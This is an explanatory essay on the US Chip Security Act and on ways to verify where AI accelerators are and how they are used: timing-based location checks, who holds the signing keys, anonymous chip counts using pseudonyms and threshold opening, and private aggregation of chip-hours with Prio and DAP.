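The last column is an inference, since the bill doesn't mention keys. The bill uses "attestations" to mean statements by companies, which no chip signs. A US company that relies on these statements must keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

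Commerce could require companies to inform its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip is still where it is allowed to be, or when there is evidence of tampering. The chips themselves would not necessarily report to the government. Companies would get a reasonable time to repair a faulty check before they had to report it. A chip that stops responding would therefore eventually be treated like one that fails the check. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's March version, which made this reporting rule compulsory. The June version says only that the final regulations "may include" it.

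Commerce could also keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip, and require anyone who designs, makes, sells, ships or guards the chips to provide the information it needs. The record has to identify individual chips, so an anonymous signature would defeat its purpose.

The bill covers chips for AI data centres but not ordinary server processors or network switches. It doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area) or new location hardware, or to regulate chips inside the United States. These clauses don't clearly prohibit Commerce from requiring the same things under another law, because the bill leaves the department's other export powers intact.

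The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. NVIDIA's monitoring tool alone covers at least 10,000 GPUs for each new employee, so BIS would probably have to leave most checking to companies and investigate the failures they report.

### The case for the bill and the case against it

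Supporters point to smuggling. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports a House committee's account of two prosecutions. US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, and four months earlier they had indicted three Chinese nationals over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted under oath on 1 December that some of the company's chips had ended up in China.

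Prosecutors acted after large shipments had allegedly taken place, which weakens the argument that the prosecutions show existing enforcement working. A regular location check might have revealed the diversion when the first chips went missing. Such a check would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in Malaysia over the internet, because those chips are where they should be. Commerce issued a separate interim rule on remote access in November 2026.

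The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster disputes the last point. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that NVIDIA representatives told him they could track the chips. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's questions. Even if Foster's account is accurate, the representatives may have meant only that a chip can answer a timed message, which is easier than making the answer reliable when the operator is trying to cheat.

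Another objection is that the checks could make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* made this argument against the original bill, which would have had Commerce study ways to alter the functions of smuggled chips. The June version drops that study and doesn't direct Commerce to require anything that meaningfully weakens a chip's cybersecurity. These changes answer the objection to kill switches better than the broader objection about security, because firmware that replies to an outside server can have bugs even if the server can't switch the chip off.

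Buyers might also prefer foreign chips that come without checks. The bill lets Commerce waive its requirements only if they harm American competitiveness, they conflict with national security, and the department's existing powers haven't solved the problem. The department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

Rehman, who has no legal training, thinks the bill is too weak. An operator that knows when an auditor is coming can move incriminating equipment beforehand or borrow chips to fill the gaps in its racks. The word "periodic" allows Commerce to choose surprise visits but doesn't require them. Rehman also objects to the deadlines. Improved checks might not become compulsory until four years after the bill passes, although Commerce could act sooner.

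### Measuring distance by delay

Of the checks that the bill names, only the timed message depends on a key inside the chip. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce and sends it back. The server stops the clock and verifies the signature. If t is the total time, p is the time the chip spent signing and v is the fastest speed at which the messages could have travelled, the distance d can't be more than

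d ≤ v × (t − p) / 2

If p is unknown, the server can set it to zero, which gives a larger but still valid limit. Light travels about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km away. In ordinary glass fibre, light travels about 200,000 km a second, and the limit is 1,000 km. Radio links carry signals at close to the vacuum speed, so the server should use 1,500 km if cheating is suspected.

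An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near the server but not that it is far from it. For the Chip Security Act, the server would need to be close enough to the chip to rule out every destination of concern.

For a server in Singapore, a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 km away, and the mainland beyond it. It doesn't distinguish Singapore from Malaysia or much of Indonesia. It also doesn't rule out the southern tip of Myanmar, which is only about 1,100 km away and is also under a US arms embargo. Excluding Myanmar would require a reply within about 7 milliseconds.

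Several servers can narrow the area. If two servers are 1,800 km apart and each one's measurement puts the chip within 1,000 km of it, the chip must be where the two circles overlap. On a flat map, the overlap is 200 km wide and about 870 km long.

Slow signatures make the method useless. The direct anonymous attestation (DAA) signatures described earlier took about 144 milliseconds with one TPM. Light could travel about 21,600 km and back in that time, and no two points on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart. A chip can avoid this by signing after the clock has stopped:

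1. The chip picks a secret random number and sends its hash to the server.
2. The server sends a nonce and starts the clock.
3. The chip combines the nonce with its random number, using a very fast calculation, and returns the result. The server stops the clock.
4. The chip reveals the random number and signs the whole exchange, including the nonce it received.

The hash stops the chip from changing its number later, and an accomplice near the server can't answer in step 3 without knowing the number. If the accomplice got the number by sending the chip a false nonce beforehand, the signature in step 4 would cover the wrong nonce. The signature could take several seconds without affecting the measured distance, so it could be anonymous. A state could then learn that some genuine chip is near Singapore without learning which one.

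### What the delay proves about a key

The server measures its distance from whichever device holds the signing key. Suppose an operator moves a GPU to Shenzhen and leaves its host computer in Singapore to forward the messages. The signal then needs at least 17 milliseconds to travel to Shenzhen and back, so the GPU fails a 10-millisecond test. But if the operator has extracted the GPU's key and put a copy in Singapore, a computer there can sign the reply in time, and the GPU passes.

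A party that holds secret material for every chip, as Intel and probably AMD do for their processors, could do the same without touching the GPU. A certifier could too, by approving a key for a GPU that doesn't exist. A state that trusts the manufacturer needs to worry only about operators stealing keys. If the state distrusts the manufacturer, it can conclude from a fast reply only that something near the server can sign with a key the manufacturer has certified.

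The operator could also move a chip between tests. Monthly tests leave about 30 days to use the chip elsewhere and return it. Hourly tests would make this impractical but would cause more false alarms when networks fail.

It isn't clear how well NVIDIA's method works. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring service uses message delays as well as telemetry to assess location, although NVIDIA's documentation doesn't mention delays. The NVIDIA official's comparison with other internet services doesn't give a measured error or show how the method would perform against an operator with a copied key, so the industry association has some reason to call it "untested". TechRadar reports that NVIDIA also plans to inspect chips in person after delivery, which would help to catch an operator who has left only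 the key behind.

### Proposals to verify how chips are used

The original Chip Security Act would also have directed Commerce to examine "workload verification", or ways to check what a chip is computing. The June version doesn't mention it. An agreement between states might, for example, ban using more than 10^26 operations to train a model without a safety evaluation. States would need something like workload verification to enforce it, because a chip in an approved building could still be part of a forbidden training run.

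*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that firmware in each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check that these records explain the snapshots. States would also have to monitor chip sales so that nobody could build up a large stock of unmonitored chips. Each chip would need to save snapshots only rarely. If a training run uses 1,000 chips and each has an independent 1% chance of saving one during the run, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%.

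Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put more of the checking next to the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate "guarantee processor" that monitors the accelerator, and an enclosure that protects both from tampering. The processor could confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model, or block a run that broke the rules. The design would be open source, and signed updates could change its rules.

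*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) relies less on any single device. It combines security features in the chips with separate monitoring devices and methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower protection. The layers are meant to be largely independent, so a state that defeated one might still be caught by another. Many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attacks.

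The designs suggest that each proposal gives power to different key holders. Under Shavit's proposal, the maker would keep both the root key and the firmware-signing key unless states insisted otherwise, and it could release firmware that skips the snapshots. With flexHEGs, whoever signs the updates decides what the chips report and allow. The signer could be the maker, one government, an international body or several parties acting together. The monitoring devices that Baker and colleagues describe could carry keys from a different authority than the chips, in which case a maker that forged a chip's report would also have to deceive the device attached to it. Reports from whistleblowers don't depend on these keys.

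### Who should hold the root and firmware keys

The table compares four ways of holding the root key that certifies chips and the key that approves their firmware. The entries are inferences from what such keys can do and assume that the chips' physical protection holds.

| Key holder | Could it forge reports? | Could it shut chips down alone? | Could it refuse to cooperate? | Could it hide a change? |
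|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Yes, and its government might force it to | It can revoke certificates, and can stop chips if the firmware allows | It can refuse to certify a customer's chips | It can sign firmware that misreports |
| One state | Yes, about its own chips or a rival's | The same | It can exclude a rival | The same |
| International body | Yes, if its staff are corrupt or someone steals the key | The same | Political deadlock could stop its work | Yes, unless members check its firmware |
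| Several parties together | Only if enough of them conspire | Depends on how many must agree to stop or renew | Enough of them can block an update | Only if enough of them approve or overlook it |

Under any of these arrangements, the operator can refuse to report. No one can use a key to force the operator to connect a chip to the network, so the agreement has to specify what happens when reports stop.

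A state with sole control of the keys could forge reports to make its own forbidden training run look harmless, or to invent evidence that a rival has broken the agreement. The forgery would have a valid signature, so the rival couldn't use the signature to prove its innocence. A government could also pressure a manufacturer that holds the keys to forge reports, so China may see keys held by an American company as much like keys held by the United States.

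Joint control makes this harder. Suppose two rival blocs each hold two signing keys, a neutral body holds a fifth, and every chip accepts new firmware only if it is signed with at least four of the five. Neither bloc can change the firmware without the other, even with the neutral body's help. But either bloc can block any update by withholding both its signatures, including an urgent repair for a bug that lets operators cheat. If three signatures were enough, one bloc and the neutral body could approve the repair, or a hidden change, against the other bloc's wishes.

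The rule for stopping chips is even more delicate. According to Newsroom America, Foster plans to introduce a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with the licence checked before the chip could connect. If such licences expire and a chip stops without a new one, the issuer can shut it down by not renewing its licence. Joint control doesn't necessarily help, because if four of the five parties have to approve each renewal, either bloc can stop every chip in the world by refusing to sign. If chips instead keep working until four parties sign an order to stop, either bloc can protect its own chips from a shutdown, even a justified one. States that fear a sudden shutdown would presumably prefer the second rule, but it makes the agreement harder to enforce.

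Sharing the root key also doesn't protect against a maker that keeps copies of the chips' secrets, since the maker could sign with those copies. To prevent this, the chips would have to generate their own secrets in the factory, and the other parties would need to watch this happen or test the design. If they only sign a list of keys that the maker sends them, their signatures add very little assurance.

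To detect hidden firmware changes, each party could build the firmware from its published source code and sign only if the resulting hash matches the maker's. The chip's report would then show whether the chip started with that version. Inspectors would have to take chips apart to detect hidden changes to circuits. If a maker had altered 1% of its chips and inspectors examined 300 at random, they would pick at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. Sampling helps only if inspectors can recognise the alteration under a microscope.

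### Owner override when the owner is under inspection

Schoen intended owner override to protect people from companies that demanded attestations. For an accelerator, the owner is the data-centre operator, the party a state wants to check. An operator with an override could report approved firmware while running something else, and the state would lose the evidence it asked for. If a government owns the data centre, the override would belong to a party to the agreement.

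The override's effect on location checks would depend on its form. Under Schoen's main proposal, the chip still signs with its own key but replaces the measurements. The server times the chip's reply itself, so false measurements don't make a distant chip look near. But Schoen also considered giving owners a copy of the private key. An operator could then leave the copy near the server and ship the chip abroad.

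The reasons for an override also apply in a data centre. A government that may lawfully ask where a chip is might also demand to know which customers use it or which software they run. A manufacturer could refuse certificates to operators that buy some of their chips from a competitor. Like a voter under a secret ballot, an operator that can't prove its answers is harder to pressure, but it also can't prove that it has kept an agreement.

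To protect the operator less destructively, the chip could sign only a fixed set of answers, such as the result of its location test and whether a training run exceeded the limit, and only for verifiers whose keys it recognises. None of these proposals depends on this. A government could not get customer names from the chip, but the answers it did get would still be true. The dispute would then be over who can change the set of answers, which is another reason to require several signatures on firmware.

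### Sealing the details for a joint body

Kursawe and Stüble's idea of encrypting the true value for a court could be adapted to accelerators. An accelerator could report that it had stayed within the limit and attach its actual operation count, encrypted for a joint body. If a dispute arose, the body would decrypt the count and compare it with the limit.

If the body waited for a dispute before opening any reports, it could be too late, because a state can't reverse a rival's finished training run. The body would therefore need to open some reports before anyone had a reason for suspicion. If it opened 5% of them at random, an operator that falsified every monthly report for a year would have a 46% chance of being caught. At 20%, the chance would be 93%, but operators would have less privacy because the body would also read a fifth of the honest reports.

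A chip could provide most of the same benefit without giving false answers. The visible part of its report would contain only a truthful yes or no about the limit, and the encrypted part would contain the exact count, times and chip model. The state would have usable evidence immediately, while commercially sensitive details would stay sealed unless the body had grounds to open them. The operator could no longer resist an improper question with a false answer, so it would have to rely on the list of permitted questions for protection.

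The decryption key raises the same problem of joint control as the firmware key, but the best threshold may differ. If each bloc held two keys and a neutral body held one, requiring four keys to open a report would let an accused bloc keep its own reports sealed. Requiring three would prevent that, but it would let the other bloc open any report whenever the neutral body agreed.

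## Counting accelerators and adding up their use without naming them

The Chip Security Act would allow a record of exported chips. That record has to identify each chip, because nobody can search for a missing accelerator without knowing which one is missing. But a state may also want to know how many accelerators are running, or how many hours they ran in total. These totals don't contain serial numbers, so the reports used to calculate them may not need serial numbers either.

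### Which questions need a chip's identity

To find a diverted chip, a regulator needs a list to check reports against. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which owners tell a central regulator which AI chips they have and where, and update it at every sale. It rates the idea as highly feasible and estimates that it would take less than a year. A report meant to confirm one entry in the registry has to identify the chip that sent it.

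Other questions require less information. If a regulator already knows of 10,000 chips and wants to know how many were active last quarter, it only has to be sure that no chip is counted twice. It can also learn their total hours of use without seeing any single chip's figure.

Some rules concern the customer rather than the chip. Ansari summarises a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could avoid this by dividing the work among several providers. The providers would have to compare their customers to catch this, but they would not have to compare chips.

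One published design comes close to anonymous reporting for accelerators. In *Penrose*, McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) propose a way for chip designers to collect performance data from 100,000 GPUs without learning which user ran what. Since someone could send made-up data, they mention that anonymous attestation or EPID could show that a report comes from a real GPU, but don't work out how. They also suggest using the H100's own certificate, which would identify the GPU. *Securing Soft IP Cores in FPGA based Reconfigurable Mobile Heterogeneous Systems* (2019) sets out direct anonymous attestation (DAA) with basenames for systems built around FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure.

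Neither design is intended to count data-centre accelerators for a regulator. The methods below come from work on phones, browsers and personal computers, and the claim that they could be applied to this task is an inference from how they work.

### One pseudonym for each chip and quarter

A regulator can use DAA with a basename that changes every quarter to count chips without identifying them. Ge and Tate, in *A Direct Anonymous Attestation Scheme for Embedded Devices*, call this "variable anonymity". For example, a basename made of a server's name and the date links only the visits a device makes to that server on that day.

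A quarterly count would work like this:

1. The regulator publishes a label, such as "Regulator, Q4 2026".
2. Each accelerator computes a pseudonym from the label and its own secret. It signs its report anonymously and proves that it computed the pseudonym correctly.
3. The regulator checks the signature and looks for the pseudonym among those it has already received. If the pseudonym is there, the regulator doesn't count the chip again.
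4. At the end of the quarter, the regulator counts the different pseudonyms.
5. A new label in January gives every chip a new pseudonym, which the regulator can't match to the old one.

The operator's host should refuse labels from earlier quarters. Otherwise the regulator could ask a chip to sign under the old and new labels in the same session and link its two pseudonyms.

Every operator also has to use the same label. If the label included the operator's name, two operators could pass one chip back and forth and each count it as their own.

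### What 9,400 pseudonyms show

Suppose the registry lists 10,000 accelerators and the regulator receives 9,400 different pseudonyms. The regulator then knows that 9,400 keys signed reports. If the issuer admitted each chip only once, at least 600 registered chips sent nothing. Those chips might be broken, in storage or smuggled, and the regulator can't tell which chips they are or who owns them.

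Waiting another quarter doesn't help much. If 9,450 chips report next time, the same 550 chips may have failed to report in both quarters, or 1,150 different chips may each have missed one report. The first pattern could mean that someone has diverted the chips, while the second looks more like routine repairs. The regulator can't tell which happened unless it can link each chip's reports across quarters.

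The regulator could narrow the search by having each operator sign for its own batch of reports. Suppose five operators have 2,000 chips each, and their counts are 1,990, 1,985, 1,995, 1,980 and 1,450. The last operator accounts for 550 of the 600 chips that didn't report, so the regulator knows where to send inspectors, although no report has identified a chip. Operators could still pass reports to each other to even out the numbers, but with a common label, each chip can add to only one operator's count.

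The regulator could also pick chips from the registry at random and ask to see them. If 600 of the 10,000 are missing, a sample of 50 has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. The regulator would learn the identities of those 50 chips, but not which reports they had sent.

Another way to look for silent chips is to monitor the data centre itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes sensors outside the chips that record power draw, and devices that sample the traffic between servers. If silent chips are running in a declared data centre, the site may use more power than its declared work requires.

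An undeclared building has no such sensors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that data centres might have to register if they consume more than 1 megawatt, which it equates to roughly 1,000 H100s. All 600 silent chips could therefore run in one building that uses too little power to have to register.

### What a stolen key adds to the count

Whether the label is quarterly or monthly, a leaked key adds at most one false chip to the count per period, and only if the real chip does not report. To hide the absence of all 600 chips, an operator would need 600 keys.

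With random bases, the operator could sign for all 600 chips with one key. Even at the 144 milliseconds per signature that researchers measured with a TPM, this would take less than a minute and a half. The regulator would see 10,000 apparently different chips and would notice a problem only if the count exceeded the number registered.

The limit fails if the issuer admits one chip under several secrets. A regulator that distrusts the manufacturer would therefore want another body to watch the admissions or compare the number of credentials with the registry.

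### Opening a signature when two of three authorities agree

Pseudonyms expose duplicates but don't identify the chip involved. If the same pseudonym appears in two countries within an hour, someone has probably copied a key, and the regulator will want to know whose chip the key came from.

Unlike DAA, an ordinary group signature scheme lets someone open a signature to identify the signer. The group's manager usually has this power, but Ge and Tate note that some schemes give it to a separate "open authority".

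In one common type of group signature, the signer encrypts a tag that identifies it and puts the result in the signature. It also proves that it encrypted the right tag. The encrypted tag has two parts:

T₁ = E × y^b and T₂ = g^b

where E is the signer's tag, y is the opener's public key, g is a public number and b is a new random number for each signature.

The small numbers from the DAA example show how this works, with all arithmetic modulo 23. Let g be 2 and the secret opening key be 4, so the public key is 2^4 = 16. A chip with tag 3 picks b = 6. Since 16^6 = 4, the chip sends T₁ = 3 × 4 = 12 and T₂ = 2^6 = 18. The opener uses its key to compute 18^4 = 4, then divides 12 by 4 to recover the tag, 3.

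A single opener could do this to every report. Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method, could prevent that by splitting the key among several authorities. It works like a straight line whose height at position 0 is the key. Each authority gets the line's height at a different position. Any two authorities can combine their points to work out the line and therefore the key, but one point alone is consistent with every possible key.

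Take the line 4 + 3i, with remainders modulo 11. The three authorities get its heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 7, 10 and 2. The first two can open the signature without the third:

1. The first authority computes 18^7 = 6 (mod 23).
2. The second computes 18^10 = 9 (mod 23).
3. The line's height at 0 is 2 × 7 − 10 = 4. The authorities therefore square the first result and divide by the second, which gives 36 / 9 = 4.
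4. They divide 12 by 4 and get 3, the chip's tag.

Neither authority shows its share to the other, so they never have to put the whole key together. They should also create the key jointly, because anyone who generated it and handed out the shares could keep a copy.

The three authorities might be the regulator, a court and a body that the operators choose. The regulator could open a report only if one of the others agreed. If hackers had an independent 5% chance of stealing each share in a given year, their chance of stealing at least two that year would be about 0.7%. The shares wouldn't be independent if one government could order two of the authorities to cooperate. Any two authorities could also open reports without telling the third.

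Opening can't identify the 600 silent chips, because they haven't signed anything.

### Adding up hours that no server sees

A pseudonymous report hides which chip sent it but shows what the chip did. Private aggregation can hide the reported figure even when the sender is known.

In *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017), each device splits its number into random-looking shares, one for each server. Each server adds up the shares it receives and publishes the sum, and the published sums together give the total.

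Suppose three accelerators worked for 100, 250 and 400 hours, and there are two servers. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 1,009, a prime number larger than the expected total.

| Accelerator | Hours | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 620 | 489 |
| B | 250 | 75 | 175 |
| C | 400 | 913 | 496 |
| Sum | 750 | 599 | 151 |

Accelerator A picks 620 at random. The other share is 100 − 620 = −520, which becomes 489 when A adds 1,009. Either share alone is consistent with any number of hours. But the servers' sums, 599 and 151, add up to 750.

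In this simple form, one dishonest device can ruin the total. For instance, it could submit shares of −300 and cancel out most of accelerator C's hours. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh therefore have each device send a proof that its number is within a permitted range. The servers check the proof together without seeing the number. The fourth quarter has 2,208 hours, so the servers could reject anything below 0 or above 2,208.

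The private sum needs a trustworthy meter as much as an ordinary report does, because a chip that worked for 400 hours and reported 40 would still pass. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another 4 years to become widespread enough. The chip would also have to split the number into shares and sign them itself, because a host that did the splitting could first replace 400 with 40.

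### Who should run the servers

Prio keeps the hours private if at least one server is honest, but the total is correct only if every server is honest. Suppose a regulator and an association of operators distrust each other, and each runs one of the two servers. The operators can be confident that the regulator won't see individual figures, because their own server won't share its half. But that server could also subtract 100 from its sum, and the regulator would have no way to tell that the published total was 650 instead of 750.

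It would be better for a neutral body to run the second server. The operators would have to trust it not to pool its shares with the regulator's, and the regulator would have to trust it to add correctly.

In the McDougall design, GPUs encrypt their figures with the chip designer's public key and send them to a separate server. The encryption lets the server add the figures without decrypting them, so it can combine encrypted versions of 100, 250 and 400 into an encrypted 750. The designer decrypts only the total. If the server's operator and the designer conspired, they could read every report.

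The calculations take little computing power. In the McDougall tests, one server could combine about 8,000 reports a second, while 100,000 GPUs would send about 33. The researchers ran the system on 32 GPUs and simulated the larger fleet. The reports contained performance data from cooperative users, so the tests provide little evidence about operators that want to cheat.

### The IETF's protocol and fake participants

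The IETF is standardizing private aggregation as the Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP). Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026) published the twentieth version of the draft, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, in October. DAP uses exactly two servers. A device encrypts one share for each server and sends both to the first, which forwards the second server's share but can't read it.

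The servers may count each report only once and release each batch's total only once. Otherwise a regulator could receive a total of 750 hours, wait for one late report, ask again and get 1,000, which would reveal that the late chip had worked for 250 hours. A batch must also contain a minimum number of reports, which the draft leaves to each user of the protocol. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023), which builds on Prio, has a similar minimum.

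Fake reports can defeat the minimum batch size. If the minimum is 100 and the regulator can submit 99 reports of its own, it can subtract them from the total and learn the one real chip's hours of use. An operator could also report fake chips to change an average. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest that devices prove their identity where practical, or attach a Privacy Pass token, a kind of anonymous admission ticket.

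Quarterly pseudonyms could limit each accelerator to one single-use token per quarter. The accelerator would sign once under the quarter's label, receive the token and attach it to its split report of hours. This adapts Camenisch's proposal for TPMs, a single-use credential containing a random serial number, the name of the service and possibly an expiry date. The office that counts chips would see the pseudonyms but not the hours, and the servers that add up the hours would see neither pseudonyms nor individual figures. A thief with one stolen key could get only one token a quarter.

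### Where anonymity fails in a data centre

All these methods hide a chip among other chips. Data centres make this difficult because a few owners have most of the chips and often run them the same way.

The network address a report comes from can reveal the operator before the regulator reads the report. Geoghegan and colleagues recommend sending reports through a proxy that removes the address, rounding the time on each report, and having devices report at regular intervals regardless of what they have measured. The McDougall design sends each report by a new route through Tor, a network that relays messages through several computers. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh warn that Tor gives no anonymity against someone who can watch the whole network, so Prio doesn't rely on it. A government that can watch a data centre's connections may be able to identify the operator from the burst of traffic when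 thousands of chips report together.

Location can identify the owner as well. If a timed message shows that an anonymous chip is within 100 km of a certain server, and the registry lists only one data centre in that area, the regulator knows whose chip it is.

The hours in a report can reveal a cluster and link its reports from one quarter to the next. Suppose 4,096 chips work together on training runs. In one quarter the regulator receives 4,096 reports of exactly 1,871 hours, and in the next, 4,096 reports of exactly 2,020 hours. It can't match individual chips, but it can be fairly sure that both sets came from the same cluster. Rounding the hours would help a little. Private aggregation avoids the problem because nobody sees the individual figures.

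A report may also show the chip's model, either directly or through its firmware measurement. If 10,000 chips are registered but one university owns all 40 of a certain model, any report showing that model identifies the university.

If the regulator publishes a total for each operator, small operators get little protection, because a total for three chips reveals almost as much as three separate reports. The regulator could combine small operators into one group, but it could then no longer tell whose chips aren't reporting. Regional totals can expose large operators too. If a region has only two operators, each can subtract its own hours from the total to find the other's.

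DAP allows the servers to add random noise to a total so that no single contribution affects it much. To hide whether one chip was busy all quarter or idle, they need noise on the order of 2,208 hours. If 9,400 chips were busy 60% of the time, the total would be about 12.5 million hours, so that noise would hardly matter. But hiding the activity of an operator with 5,000 chips would require noise on the order of 11 million hours, which would make the total useless. McDougall and colleagues decided against noise because it spoiled the fine-grained data they wanted.

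Operators that worry about rivals probably care more about hiding the size and activity of a whole fleet than about hiding one chip. Quarterly pseudonyms don't hide a fleet's size or activity if the regulator can tell which operator sent each report. Private totals hide them only when several operators of similar size report together.

### The least identifying design for each task

Some tasks don't need a report from each chip. In the flexHEG proposal by Petrie and colleagues, the guarantee processors in a cluster would combine their detailed figures into a single claim, such as that a model used fewer than a set number of operations. A regulator could also roughly estimate a site's activity from its electricity meter. Ansari notes that a regulator can't distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation by power use alone, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

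The table gives the design that works while revealing the least about individual chips. All designs that rely on chip signatures assume that the operator lets the chips report.

| Task | Least identifying design | What the regulator learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a diverted chip | Registry and a certificate for each chip | The chip, its owner and its registered location | An operator with a copied key can report for a chip that has left |
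| Count active chips | One pseudonym per chip per quarter | The number of different keys that reported | It can't say which chips are silent or why |
| Find the operator with silent chips | The same pseudonyms, with each operator signing for its batch | The number of reporting chips in each fleet | Operators can lend each other reports |
| Trace a suspicious report | Openable group signature with a split key | The chip's identity, if two of three authorities agree | Two authorities can open reports secretly |
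| Total the hours worked | Private aggregation, with one token per chip | The total | A dishonest server or meter can falsify it |
| Check a training run against a limit | One joint claim from the chips in the run | Whether the run stayed within the limit | The hardware is still a proposal |
| Find customers above a compute threshold | Providers' billing records | The customer and its chip-hours | Customers can divide work among providers |
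| Estimate a site's activity roughly | Electricity meter | The site's power use | Other computing can look like AI training |
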